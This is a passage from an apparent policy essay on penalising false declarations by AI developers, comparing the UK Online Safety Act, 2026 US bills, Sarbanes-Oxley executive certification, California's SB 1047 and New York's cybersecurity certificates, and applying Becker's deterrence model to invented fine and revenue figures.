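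Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is narrower. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. The company commits an offence if it knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer. The named manager then also commits an offence if he or she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

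This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of divided knowledge. The manager knows in advance who will be answerable, and the court examines what that person did to check the answer. But prosecutors still have to prove that the company itself knew the answer was false or was reckless about whether it was, so an honest, careful error leads to no charge. The act applies to services such as social networks and search engines and does not require declarations about training runs.

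No prosecution of a named manager has been reported since the information offences took effect in January 2024. Ofcom has instead fined companies, including the message board 4chan, which it fined £20,000 in 2025 for ignoring an information request. The clause may still prompt managers to check answers more carefully. Without a prosecution, there is little evidence of how a court would interpret "all reasonable steps".

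### The case for prison

When a company pays a fine, its shareholders bear the cost. The executive who chose to lie may lose a bonus, but can gain far more if the company stays ahead of its competitors and its shares rise. Even a personal fine may mean little to a billionaire. Prison takes time from executives however rich they are, and the company cannot serve the sentence for them.

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Baker (2026) compares developing dangerous AI models without safeguards to drunk driving, which courts punish with prison because it makes an accident far more likely. He wants the heads of AI companies to understand that they could lose their money and spend much of the rest of their lives in prison. His argument concerns harm, but his reasoning about incentives also applies to an executive deciding whether to sign a false report.

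A long prison sentence deters little if an executive does not expect to be convicted. American courts imprison chief executives for lying, but mostly for lying to people who then lost money. Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the blood-testing company Theranos, received more than 11 years for deceiving investors, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX received 25 years. In both cases the victims could describe their losses to a jury. A regulator that received a false compute figure would have no comparable loss, and the best witnesses to the lie might all work for the defendant.

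The wrong people may also go to prison. American courts imprisoned two Volkswagen employees over the company's deception, an engineer and a middle manager, and prosecutors charged only one person at Boeing, a pilot. Junior staff write the messages and attend the meetings, so they leave the evidence. Prosecutors answer that they often have to start with junior staff and offer them leniency in exchange for testimony against their superiors. The Volkswagen engineer, James Liang, cooperated, but his testimony did not bring the company's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, before an American court. In an AI company, the engineer who compiled the compute total would be much easier to charge than the executive who made clear that it should stay below the threshold.

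Baker prefers state prosecutors to federal ones because he expects that, after a major incident, the Justice Department under President Trump would start a case mainly to extract a payoff for dropping it. Section 1001 is particularly open to such abuse because it is so broad. In September 2025, a federal prosecutor charged the former FBI director James Comey under section 1001 with lying to Congress, days after Trump had publicly demanded action against him. A judge dismissed the case two months later because the government had appointed the prosecutor unlawfully. Whatever the merits of that charge, an AI executive who had criticised a president could reasonably fear a similar one.

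State prosecutors are independent of the president, but many are elected and have political ambitions. They would have fewer statements to prosecute if the FRONTIER bill became law, because it would probably end developers' duties to file reports with the states. An independent regulator that had to approve each prosecution, or publish its reasons for declining one, would reduce the risk of political charges, but no American AI law creates such a check.

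### Who pays an executive's costs

Companies often pay the civil penalties imposed on individuals, which can make them less effective as a milder alternative to prison. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where a company may indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. Indemnification can cover legal fees and settlements, as well as criminal fines if the officer had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. If the officer wins, the company must repay the defence costs. Companies also commonly advance legal fees during a case, in return for the officer's promise to repay them if found ineligible for indemnification.

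An officer who deliberately lies fails the good-faith test, but few cases last long enough for a court to decide whether anyone lied. If the officer settles without admitting anything, the company's own directors or lawyers usually decide instead. Most directors' and officers' insurance policies similarly exclude deliberate fraud only after a final court ruling, so the insurer pays if the parties settle first.

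In 2021 Volkswagen settled its claims against former executives over the diesel emissions scandal for about €288 million. Insurers paid €270 million of that, and former chief executive Martin Winterkorn agreed to pay about €11 million.

Legislators can limit these payments. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority prohibits the firms it regulates from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. German company law requires board members to bear at least 10 percent of any insured loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary, although they can buy personal insurance for that share. An AI law could combine a personal penalty for false declarations with a ban on reimbursement. The ban would also need to cover disguised reimbursement, such as a later pay rise. It should let the company pay legal fees until a court has ruled, because an innocent engineer could not otherwise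 afford to defend herself.

### The American proposals of 2026

Several members of Congress want criminal liability for AI companies and their leaders. Most of their proposals would punish harm or forbidden development, and hardly any concern lying.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October, a few weeks after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the federal anti-hacking statute to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to develop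 responsibly "or face prison time".

The phrase "reason to know" matters because existing criminal law is hard to apply to unpredictable systems. According to an article on Mondaq, this unpredictability may shield developers from offences that require knowledge or intent. The article describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known of the defect and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Hawley and Murphy's standard is closer to negligence and would make convictions easier. A prosecution for lying does not have this problem, because a developer can know what its own test results were when it reports them, however unpredictable the model is.

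The two kinds of liability can also work against each other. A transparency report that describes a model's hacking ability would help prove under the Hawley–Murphy bill that the developer knew of the danger. A developer might therefore prefer to publish a vague report or skip the test, unless the penalty for a false or incomplete declaration were comparable. The "reason to know" standard limits the benefit of skipping the test, but it does not encourage a developer to publish a bad result.

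The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had written rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers who recklessly violated the act could face up to 20 years in prison. Common Dreams reports that a company that illegally developed such a system would lose the right to do business. The crime would be the development itself, though a false compute figure might help prosecutors prove that a company had tried to evade the ban.

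The FRONTIER bill reserves prison for people who wilfully violate an emergency order, or who wilfully direct, induce or procure a violation. The second group would include an executive who ordered staff to keep running a suspended model, even if the executive never operated it personally. An executive who lied in a quarterly risk summary would face no criminal charge under the bill itself.

Nair's *Three Bills, Three Theories* reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, has proposed using the state's law on aiding and abetting crimes against people who build and deploy AI systems. This too is liability for harm. If Florida kept the usual requirement that a helper intend the crime to succeed, prosecutors could rarely convict a developer whose product had many lawful uses.

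In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This proposal has no criminal clause, but it might do the most to punish lying, because a company that knowingly sent false proof would be lying to a federal department and section 1001 would apply. The measure's prospects are poor because President Trump maintains that existing powers are enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He is largely right about the power to prosecute lies to federal agencies, but section 1001 does not require developers to tell those agencies anything.

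## Executive certification on the Sarbanes-Oxley model

In a large company, an executive accused of lying to a federal agency can often reply that nobody told her the statement was false. Congress faced the same problem after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told a congressional committee that he was not an accountant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, made the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that reports to the SEC certify its accounts. An AI law could require the same executive certification for developers' declarations about their models.

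### What the two officers sign

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material untruth or misleading omission and fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to ensure that important facts reach them. They must state that they have recently evaluated those controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by the staff who run the controls.

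Congress gave the SEC 30 days to put the certification requirement into effect, according to the SEC's *Final Rule*. Dorsey & Whitney's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002) explains that each officer signs separately and may not change the prescribed wording in any respect. An officer with doubts therefore cannot soften the wording and has to correct the report, disclose the problem or refuse to sign.

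Section 906 requires a shorter certificate stating that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that the report falls short faces up to ten years in prison, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to twenty, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*. The maximum fines are $1 million and $5 million, respectively.

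Section 906 sets no clear penalty for an officer who files no certificate. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2003), the Justice Department said it could prosecute a wilful failure to file under the general criminal clause of the securities laws. An AI law would need its own penalty for a missing certificate. Otherwise, an executive who knew a figure was false could avoid the penalty for false certification by not signing.

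Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The company therefore has to document and test its controls, which gives the officers a basis for the certifications they sign under section 302.

The Act does not specify how two people can vouch for the accounts of a company with tens of thousands of employees. Many companies use sub-certification, in which managers sign similar statements about their own part of the business before the top officers sign for the whole. In the invented case, the head of the original training run would sign for 0.9 × 10^26 operations and the head of reinforcement learning for 0.4 × 10^26. An executive who certified a total of 0.9 × 10^26 would contradict a document in the company's own files. Sub-certificates can also protect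 an executive. If the head of reinforcement learning had signed for zero, an executive who reasonably relied on that figure would probably be innocent.

### What a signature changes in law

Companies already had to report accurately before 2002. The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) explained that certification still increased the risk to top officers, because individual criminal liability depends on personal knowledge and participation, and an officer who must certify a report has to take part in preparing it. She can no longer say that the report was someone else's job. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* advised officers to read and understand the entire filing and to be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it. This requires them to question their subordinates, and a subordinate who lies in a written answer creates evidence.

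An officer who signs a false certification can still sometimes plead ignorance, because section 302 covers only what the officer knows and section 906 makes false certification a crime only if the officer knew it was false. An officer who asked sensible questions and received false answers has committed no crime, but one who never asked is in a weaker position, at least in a civil case. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint against a chief executive who allegedly signed both a filing and its certification without reading either. The complaint also alleged forged auditors' reports, but Posner points out that the SEC could bring the certification charge over much less serious conduct.

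Lawyers disagree about how careful the officer must be. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) describes section 302 as implying strict liability. *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), co-written by the law professor Marc Steinberg, says that the section covers negligent and intentional conduct. This second reading fits the statute better, because a certificate "based on the officer's knowledge" is not false merely because the report turns out to be wrong.

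A law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argues for making reckless certification a crime too. A recklessness offence would cover an executive who suspected that the compute total was incomplete and signed anyway. Applying the offence to statements about what a model can do would be riskier, since almost anyone who signs such a statement has some doubts.

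### Did certification work?

On 27 June 2002, before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC created a natural experiment by ordering the top officers of 688 large companies to certify their accounts under oath by 14 August. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movements in share prices when companies certified, and none on about 15 August for the companies that had not. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

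*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang et al., 2006) studied the same order and found the opposite. On average, the shares of certifying companies rose by more than expected, which the paper attributes to greater trust in the accounts. Both results are uncertain because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act between the order and the deadline, and many companies filed incomplete certificates. Only 334 met the requirements in full by the end of the day after the deadline. Event studies like these can also show only whether investors learned anything from the signatures, not whether an officer who expects to sign every quarter lies less often.

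The evidence on the Act as a whole is somewhat better. About a decade after it passed, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the research linking the improvement to the Act was weak. Restatements, in which companies correct earlier accounts, rose to roughly 1,800 in 2006 and fell by more than half by 2009. New controls may have exposed old errors and then prevented new ones, though regulators also changed the audit rules in those years.

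The evidence is strongest for the internal controls. In a 2008 study, Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and three co-authors found that companies reporting weak controls had less reliable earnings figures, and that the figures improved when companies fixed the weaknesses. The companies chose whether to fix them, so better management may explain part of the improvement.

Controls were also the most expensive part. The SEC first estimated that section 404 would cost a company about $91,000 a year. A later SEC survey found that companies subject to the auditor's opinion spent an average of about $2.9 million before regulators relaxed the rules in 2007 and $2.3 million afterward. Smaller companies paid more relative to their size. Such a sum would be minor for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

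The SEC has rarely penalized executives for false certification alone. From 2020 to 2024, it brought fewer than two dozen actions alleging a breach of the certification rule, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, although it filed 784 enforcement actions in total in fiscal year 2023 alone. In more than 20 years, it has apparently brought one case solely for knowingly false certification and none solely for negligent certification. Most of the defendants ran small companies, as did those in the early cases described in Compliance Week's *SEC brings new actions for certification violations*. Carter Ledyard & Milburn found the SEC reluctant to act unless there was fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

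Steinberg and his co-author call this a deliberate policy choice and a failure to carry out Congress's intent. A more charitable explanation is that once the SEC can prove fraud, the certificate adds little to the case. Either way, an executive at a large company who signs carelessly has faced little risk of SEC action.

### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

No published count of criminal prosecutions under section 906 appears to exist. The best-known defendant is Richard Scrushy, who founded HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. The judge refused to strike down section 906 as unconstitutionally vague, but the jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges in June 2005.

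The certification charge against Scrushy carried up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reports that it was one of about three dozen charges and that the jury had to complete a 37-page verdict form. A lawyer told the newspaper that the charges "all kind of blended together" and that prosecutors would probably bring fewer next time. Another said that if the jurors had believed Scrushy knew of the fraud, they would logically have convicted him of false certification too.

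The certificate had not made it any easier for prosecutors to prove what Scrushy knew, and he maintained that his subordinates had deceived him. In 2009, an Alabama judge decided a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower. He found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. For a false AI declaration, a civil penalty on the signer would therefore be easier to impose than a prison sentence.

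### California's perjury clause

California came close to copying the criminal part of this model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended that April, would have required developers to decide before training a large model whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If a developer concluded that it could, it would have had to certify the basis for that conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

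A developer that could not exclude the danger had to adopt safeguards and send the agency an annual certificate of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the company's safety measures would be insufficient.

The perjury clause therefore applied to a prediction about a model that did not yet exist. An honest but wrong prediction was not perjury. The bill also treated a developer as compliant after a good-faith error if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

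Opponents of SB 1047 warned that its perjury clause could send developers to jail. A letter organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called this "categorically false". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* supported him, because perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state as true something they know is false. *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more accurate. It warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the agency could mean jail for perjury, but did not add that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

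Wiener removed the clause in August 2024. His office said that opponents had misrepresented it and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the Attorney General, and that the bill created no new criminal liability.

But the same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose false statement to the Attorney General caused neither would have owed no penalty under the bill, though Calvin notes that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, Wiener wrote SB 53 without a requirement that an executive sign anything.

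Wiener could have answered the critics with a narrower change, keeping the perjury penalty for statements of fact, such as which tests the company had run and their results, and removing it for predictions about how people would misuse the model. Nobody could then have claimed that a developer might go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York already requires executives to certify compliance in a technical field, cybersecurity. The regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, covers banks, insurers and other companies that the Department of Financial Services licenses. Under section 500.17, each company must tell the department by 15 April every year whether it materially complied in the previous calendar year. Since a 2023 amendment, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing. They must base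 a certificate of compliance on records that demonstrate it, and the company must keep those records for five years.

A company that did not comply instead files an acknowledgement that lists the sections it breached, describes how serious the failures were and gives a timetable for fixing them. The same two people sign it. This gives executives whose company did not comply an honest form to sign, which neither Sarbanes-Oxley certificate does. It also makes a false certificate harder to excuse, because the executives could have chosen the other form.

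The department penalises false certificates. In 2021, the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance for 2019 without having fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million in 2022 for a range of failures, including an improper certificate. The department did not fine the person who signed in either case. Each certificate was an extra violation that the department could prove from documents, without having to show intent.

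New York had a similar dispute to the one over SB 1047. In 2015, the same department proposed that senior officers certify their banks' systems for detecting money laundering, and warned that an officer who filed an incorrect certificate could face criminal penalties. Banks objected that officers might be prosecuted for honest mistakes. The final rule in 2016 kept the annual signature but dropped the specific warning about criminal penalties.

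The department will also contain the office that administers the RAISE Act, so the office's officials will have colleagues with years of experience with certificates. The act does not require an executive to sign for a developer's safety framework or risk summaries, but the office could use its rule-making power to require an annual certificate with the same two options. A developer might challenge the rule by arguing that the legislature said nothing about personal certification. The office would have a stronger legal basis for requiring certification in the registration statement, because the act expressly lets the office decide the statement's form.

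### Who would sign for an AI developer

California, New York and Illinois place the duty to declare on the developer and do not require a named officer to vouch for the contents. The EU AI Act comes closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley model for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The provider must draw up a declaration that the system conforms to the law, and someone must sign it for the company, giving their name and position. That person need not be a senior executive, and the act's fines apply to the company. Providers of general-purpose models have no equivalent duty.

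The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER bill requires several signatures from people outside the developer. The lead auditor of a large developer certifies the results of the annual audit. For a very large developer, the lead partner of the licensed verification organisation certifies that its assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. The developer then sends the government its own report on the findings, which the bill does not require an executive to sign. The outside certifiers depend on the developer for most of the facts they certify.

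Congress could correct this by requiring a signature on the developer's report and on its quarterly summaries of internal risk. Section 1001 would then cover a knowingly false certificate.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, goes further. It argues that AI developers work under the conditions that produced the accounting scandals: they know far more than outsiders, report on themselves, and profit from favourable reports. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. The diagnosis is persuasive, but the paper would apply the model to claims about capability and whether a product is ready for release, which are much harder to certify than a company's cash balance.

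In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) would instead give the job of certification to safety officers designated by each developer. Officers who approve the required evaluations could need a licence from a body similar to FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Thomas argues that the licence would make them personally accountable and would remain valid if they changed employer. Companies that deploy approved open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would attest "under penalty" that they had not weakened the safeguards.

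A licensed safety officer would understand the tests better than a chief executive, and might refuse to sign because losing the licence could end their career. But the chief executive usually decides when to release a model and can replace a safety officer who objects. They could both be required to sign, following the model of New York's cybersecurity rule. The safety officer would vouch for the tests, and the chief executive would state that the company had given the safety officer the necessary time, staff and records.

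### A specimen certificate

The table lists seven sentences that a law might prescribe for a certificate covering the invented training run, and shows which of them an executive could reasonably sign.

| Sentence | Evidence that would show it was false | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| I have read this declaration and the records listed in the annex. | Messages, document access logs | Yes |
| Training the model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, including all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to date. | Training logs, chip records, cloud bills | Yes, with a stated method and margin of error |
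| The head of every team that trained the model has signed for that team's share, and the shares add up to this total. | A missing or contradictory sub-certificate | Yes |
| I know of no serious weakness in how the company records training, except those listed. | Internal reviews, staff complaints | Yes, once the company has tested its records |
| The annex lists every test of catastrophic risk that the company ran on this model, with the result. | Test logs, testimony from testers | Yes, if the law defines a test |
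| The company followed its safety framework. | A comparison of the framework with what staff did | Only if the framework is specific |
| The model is safe. | Possibly a disaster | No |

The regulator most needs the sentence stating the compute total, but an executive who believed a manager's false figure would not be convicted on it. The sentence about team heads is more useful against her because it describes what she did herself. When she signed, she either knew she had never collected a signature from the head of reinforcement learning or had the figure of 0.4 in front of her. The manager could still persuade the head of reinforcement learning to sign for zero, but he would then need an accomplice willing to lie in writing.

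The list covers every test the company ran, so a developer could not leave out alarming results by calling those tests exploratory research. The word "test" needs a workable definition, because engineers try out models informally all day. A law could define a test as any planned attempt to measure a dangerous ability, provided someone recorded the result. Some staff might then avoid recording results, although a company that kept no records would struggle to sign the sentence about weaknesses.

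An executive can safely certify that her company followed a vague framework, but she would take a real risk in certifying that it had tested the model every four weeks.

Nobody should certify that a model is safe. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it has none, and users may later combine the model with tools that the testers never had. A cautious executive would refuse to sign, while a reckless one would sign and claim that the certification was her sincere opinion. A court would struggle to find that opinion false without proof that she did not believe it.

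The law could instead require executives to certify what they have heard from the people who know the model best: "Nobody responsible for testing this model has told me that we should not release it, except those named in the annex." An executive knows whether that is true. The regulator would learn of any dissent, and a tester who had objected would know the certificate was false if it left out her name. But executives might discourage testers from objecting, so testers would need a way to tell the regulator directly.

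### Certifying without accounting standards

One objection is that Sarbanes-Oxley certificates depend on accounting standards, and AI developers have no such rules for testing models. An executive who certifies that accounts "fairly present" a company's finances can rely on thousands of pages of rules about when to record a sale or write off a debt, and a court can compare the accounts with those rules. For AI developers, even the meaning of a compute total is less clear than it looks.

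There are two common ways to estimate the computation used in the original run in the invented case. A standard rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by six. With 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives 0.9 × 10^26 operations. The other method uses the hardware. If 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 130 days at 40 percent of that speed, the total is again about 0.9 × 10^26. If the true rate was 45 percent, the total is just over 1.0 × 10^26, and the original run alone crosses the legal threshold.

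Reinforcement learning creates a larger problem. The model generates many answers, and the developer then uses the best ones to adjust it. The state laws count the computing power used for reinforcement learning but do not say whether that includes generating the answers. Suppose that generation used 0.32 of the 0.4 × 10^26 operations in the second stage. A developer that left it out would report a total of 0.98 × 10^26, just below the threshold, and its executive could sign the certification in good faith.

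Regulators can settle such questions without a complete code of AI accounting. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models describe both methods of estimation and accept a figure that the provider reasonably believes is accurate to within 30 percent. The false figure of 0.9 would still fail, because it is about 31 percent below the true total of 1.3. An American regulator could publish similar rules and require the certificate to name the method. An executive would then certify that the company had followed a known procedure, much as she does with financial accounts.

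The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also weakens the objection. Officers began certifying their companies' controls in August 2002, but the new audit regulator did not issue its standard for auditing those controls until 2004, and the certificates created demand for that standard. Executives also certify their companies' accounts every quarter, even though accounts contain many judgements, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

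The objection remains strong for tests of dangerous abilities. Two competent teams can test whether the same model helps users make biological weapons and reach different results because one used better prompts or gave the model more time. Until experts agree on a method, an executive can certify which tests the company ran and their results, but should not have to certify that the tests were good enough.

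### When a developer sells shares to the public

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed on the stock market, so their chief executives and finance chiefs sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates every quarter. The act will also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they list. Anthropic has already filed to sell shares.

Before a company lists its shares, its chief executive, finance chief, main accounting officer and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the company and everyone who signed. The company has almost no defence, but the individuals can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. This is stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate because the burden of proof is on the person who signed. For example,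 if a developer's registration statement described its test environments as secure, each signer would need a reasonable basis for that claim.

A newly listed company must file certificates under sections 302 and 906 with its first quarterly or annual report after the offering. It can leave the section 404 assessment out of its first annual report but must include it in the second. Congress allows young companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion to omit the auditor's opinion on controls for up to five years, but OpenAI and Anthropic have revenues far above that limit.

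These certificates cover what a company tells investors. They do not cover a confidential risk summary for a state agency or a transparency report on a website, unless the company repeats the contents in an SEC filing or leaves out of the filing something that investors needed to know. In the invented case, a finance chief who certified the developer's accounts would not be certifying its compute total.

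The size of the penalty would partly determine whether the false total mattered to investors. California's maximum of $6 million is about 0.3 percent of the developer's annual revenue, which investors might reasonably ignore. The FRONTIER bill's maximum of $734 million is roughly a third of annual revenue, and hiding a liability of that size would almost certainly be material. The SEC warns companies that even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals unlawful conduct. Still, when an AI law's fines are low, a company's lawyers can more easily argue that a violation need not appear in its SEC filings. If the violation is left out, the executives' certificates do not cover it.

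## Whether a fine can outweigh the gain from a false declaration

If investors can ignore a $6 million penalty, the company that risks it probably can too. Whether a larger fine would deter the company from lying depends on what it would gain, how likely the authorities are to catch it, and what else it would lose if caught. Economists have a simple model of this decision that gives legislators a figure to compare with the fines in the AI laws.

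### The condition for a profitable lie

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. The offence brings the offender Y. With probability p a court convicts him, and the punishment costs him the equivalent of f. His expected utility, meaning his average satisfaction over the two outcomes, is

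p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. An offender who cares only about the average amount of money is "risk-neutral". For him, the expression simplifies to Y − pf.

For an AI developer, let g be the extra profit from a false declaration compared with a true one. If the authorities catch and punish the developer, it pays a fine F and suffers other losses R, such as customers who leave. An honest developer gets no extra profit, and a dishonest one gets g − p × (F + R) on average. A risk-neutral developer therefore lies when

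g > p × (F + R)

Dividing both sides by p shows that deterrence requires a total sanction, F + R, of at least g/p. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction. The expected penalty, p × F, is $100, so the fine alone would not deter an offence worth $150.

In this model the developer keeps g even after the false declaration is exposed, so F includes any profit a court orders it to give up (disgorgement). Disgorgement alone cannot deter a risk-neutral company unless detection is certain, because the company sometimes keeps the money and never ends up worse off than if it had been honest. A fine of twice the gain, one of the maximums in federal criminal law, deters such a company only if the chance of conviction is at least one half. If the chance is one in ten, the fine must be at least ten times the gain.

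Polinsky and Shavell's economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) bases the ideal fine on the harm h instead of the gain g, which gives h/p, where p is the probability of detection. Under this rule, a factory whose output is worth more than the damage it causes keeps operating and pays the fine. This suits some kinds of pollution, but a regulator could not rely on declarations if companies could pay to falsify them. Becker notes that a government interested only in deterrence could make the punishment exceed the gain, and Stigler doubts that society should count an offender's gain as a benefit at all. For false declarations, g/p is therefore the better minimum, although h/p would be higher if a lie endangered many people.

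Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, because they reduce the advantage of honesty. Suppose a dishonest developer has a 10 percent chance of a penalty and an honest one has a 2 percent chance, perhaps because a court mistakes a failed test for a concealed result. Lying then adds only 8 percentage points of risk, so to outweigh a gain of g, the sanction must be at least g/0.08. A good-faith exception reduces the risk to honest companies, but it may also let some liars escape punishment.

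Few people who run AI companies are likely to be risk-neutral. Becker shows that raising the chance of conviction deters people who enjoy risk more than raising the punishment by the same proportion, and that the opposite is true for people who dislike risk. A founder who has staked a career on an uncertain technology may well enjoy risk, and would then respond more to frequent checks than to a huge fine that is almost never imposed. Deterrence also depends on how likely executives think punishment is, which may differ from the actual chance.

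### A lie worth $2 billion

The following assumptions are invented to show how the model works:

- Telling the truth would delay a model's release by two months.
- The delay would cost $2 billion in profit that the company could never recover.
- The chance that the authorities discover the lie and penalise the company is 10 percent.
- The company is risk-neutral and treats a dollar paid later as equal to a dollar today.

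The total sanction must then reach $2 billion divided by 0.1, or $20 billion. The table compares this with a single $1 million penalty, a $1 million daily penalty for a year, and a penalty of 3 percent of a company's $40 billion annual revenue.

| Fine | Largest gain it deters if p is 10% and R is zero | R needed if p is 10% | R needed if detection is certain | p needed if R is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
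| $1 million | $100,000 | $19.999 billion | $1.999 billion | 20.0% |
| $365 million | $36.5 million | $19.635 billion | $1.635 billion | 19.3% |
| $1.2 billion | $120 million | $18.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17.9% |

None of the three fines deters this lie by itself, even if detection is certain, because each is smaller than the gain. With R at $10 billion, the company's other losses provide nearly all the deterrence, and replacing the smallest fine with the largest lowers the chance of detection needed to deter the lie by only about two percentage points.

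A daily penalty of $1 million would have to run for 2,000 days to equal the gain, and for about 55 years to reach $20 billion. A turnover-based fine would have to be half of the company's annual revenue.

Becker's analysis is famous for the idea that a government can deter crime cheaply by setting very high fines and spending little on catching offenders. If the fine doubles and the chance of conviction halves, the expected penalty stays the same and the government saves money. The American state laws provide little money for checking declarations but lack the high fines that would make up for it.

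### How the fines compare with revenue

The $40 billion in the example is four times OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly figure to a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI has not published audited accounts that would confirm it.

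Annualised figures, which project a short recent period over a whole year, are even less certain. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says OpenAI told investors it had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of September, but another report put the figure at $70 billion. Three percent of those figures would be $1.5 billion or $2.1 billion, both far below $20 billion.

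Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. However, the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is preliminary, and the company may still change it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. Gulf News warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so their totals are not directly comparable.

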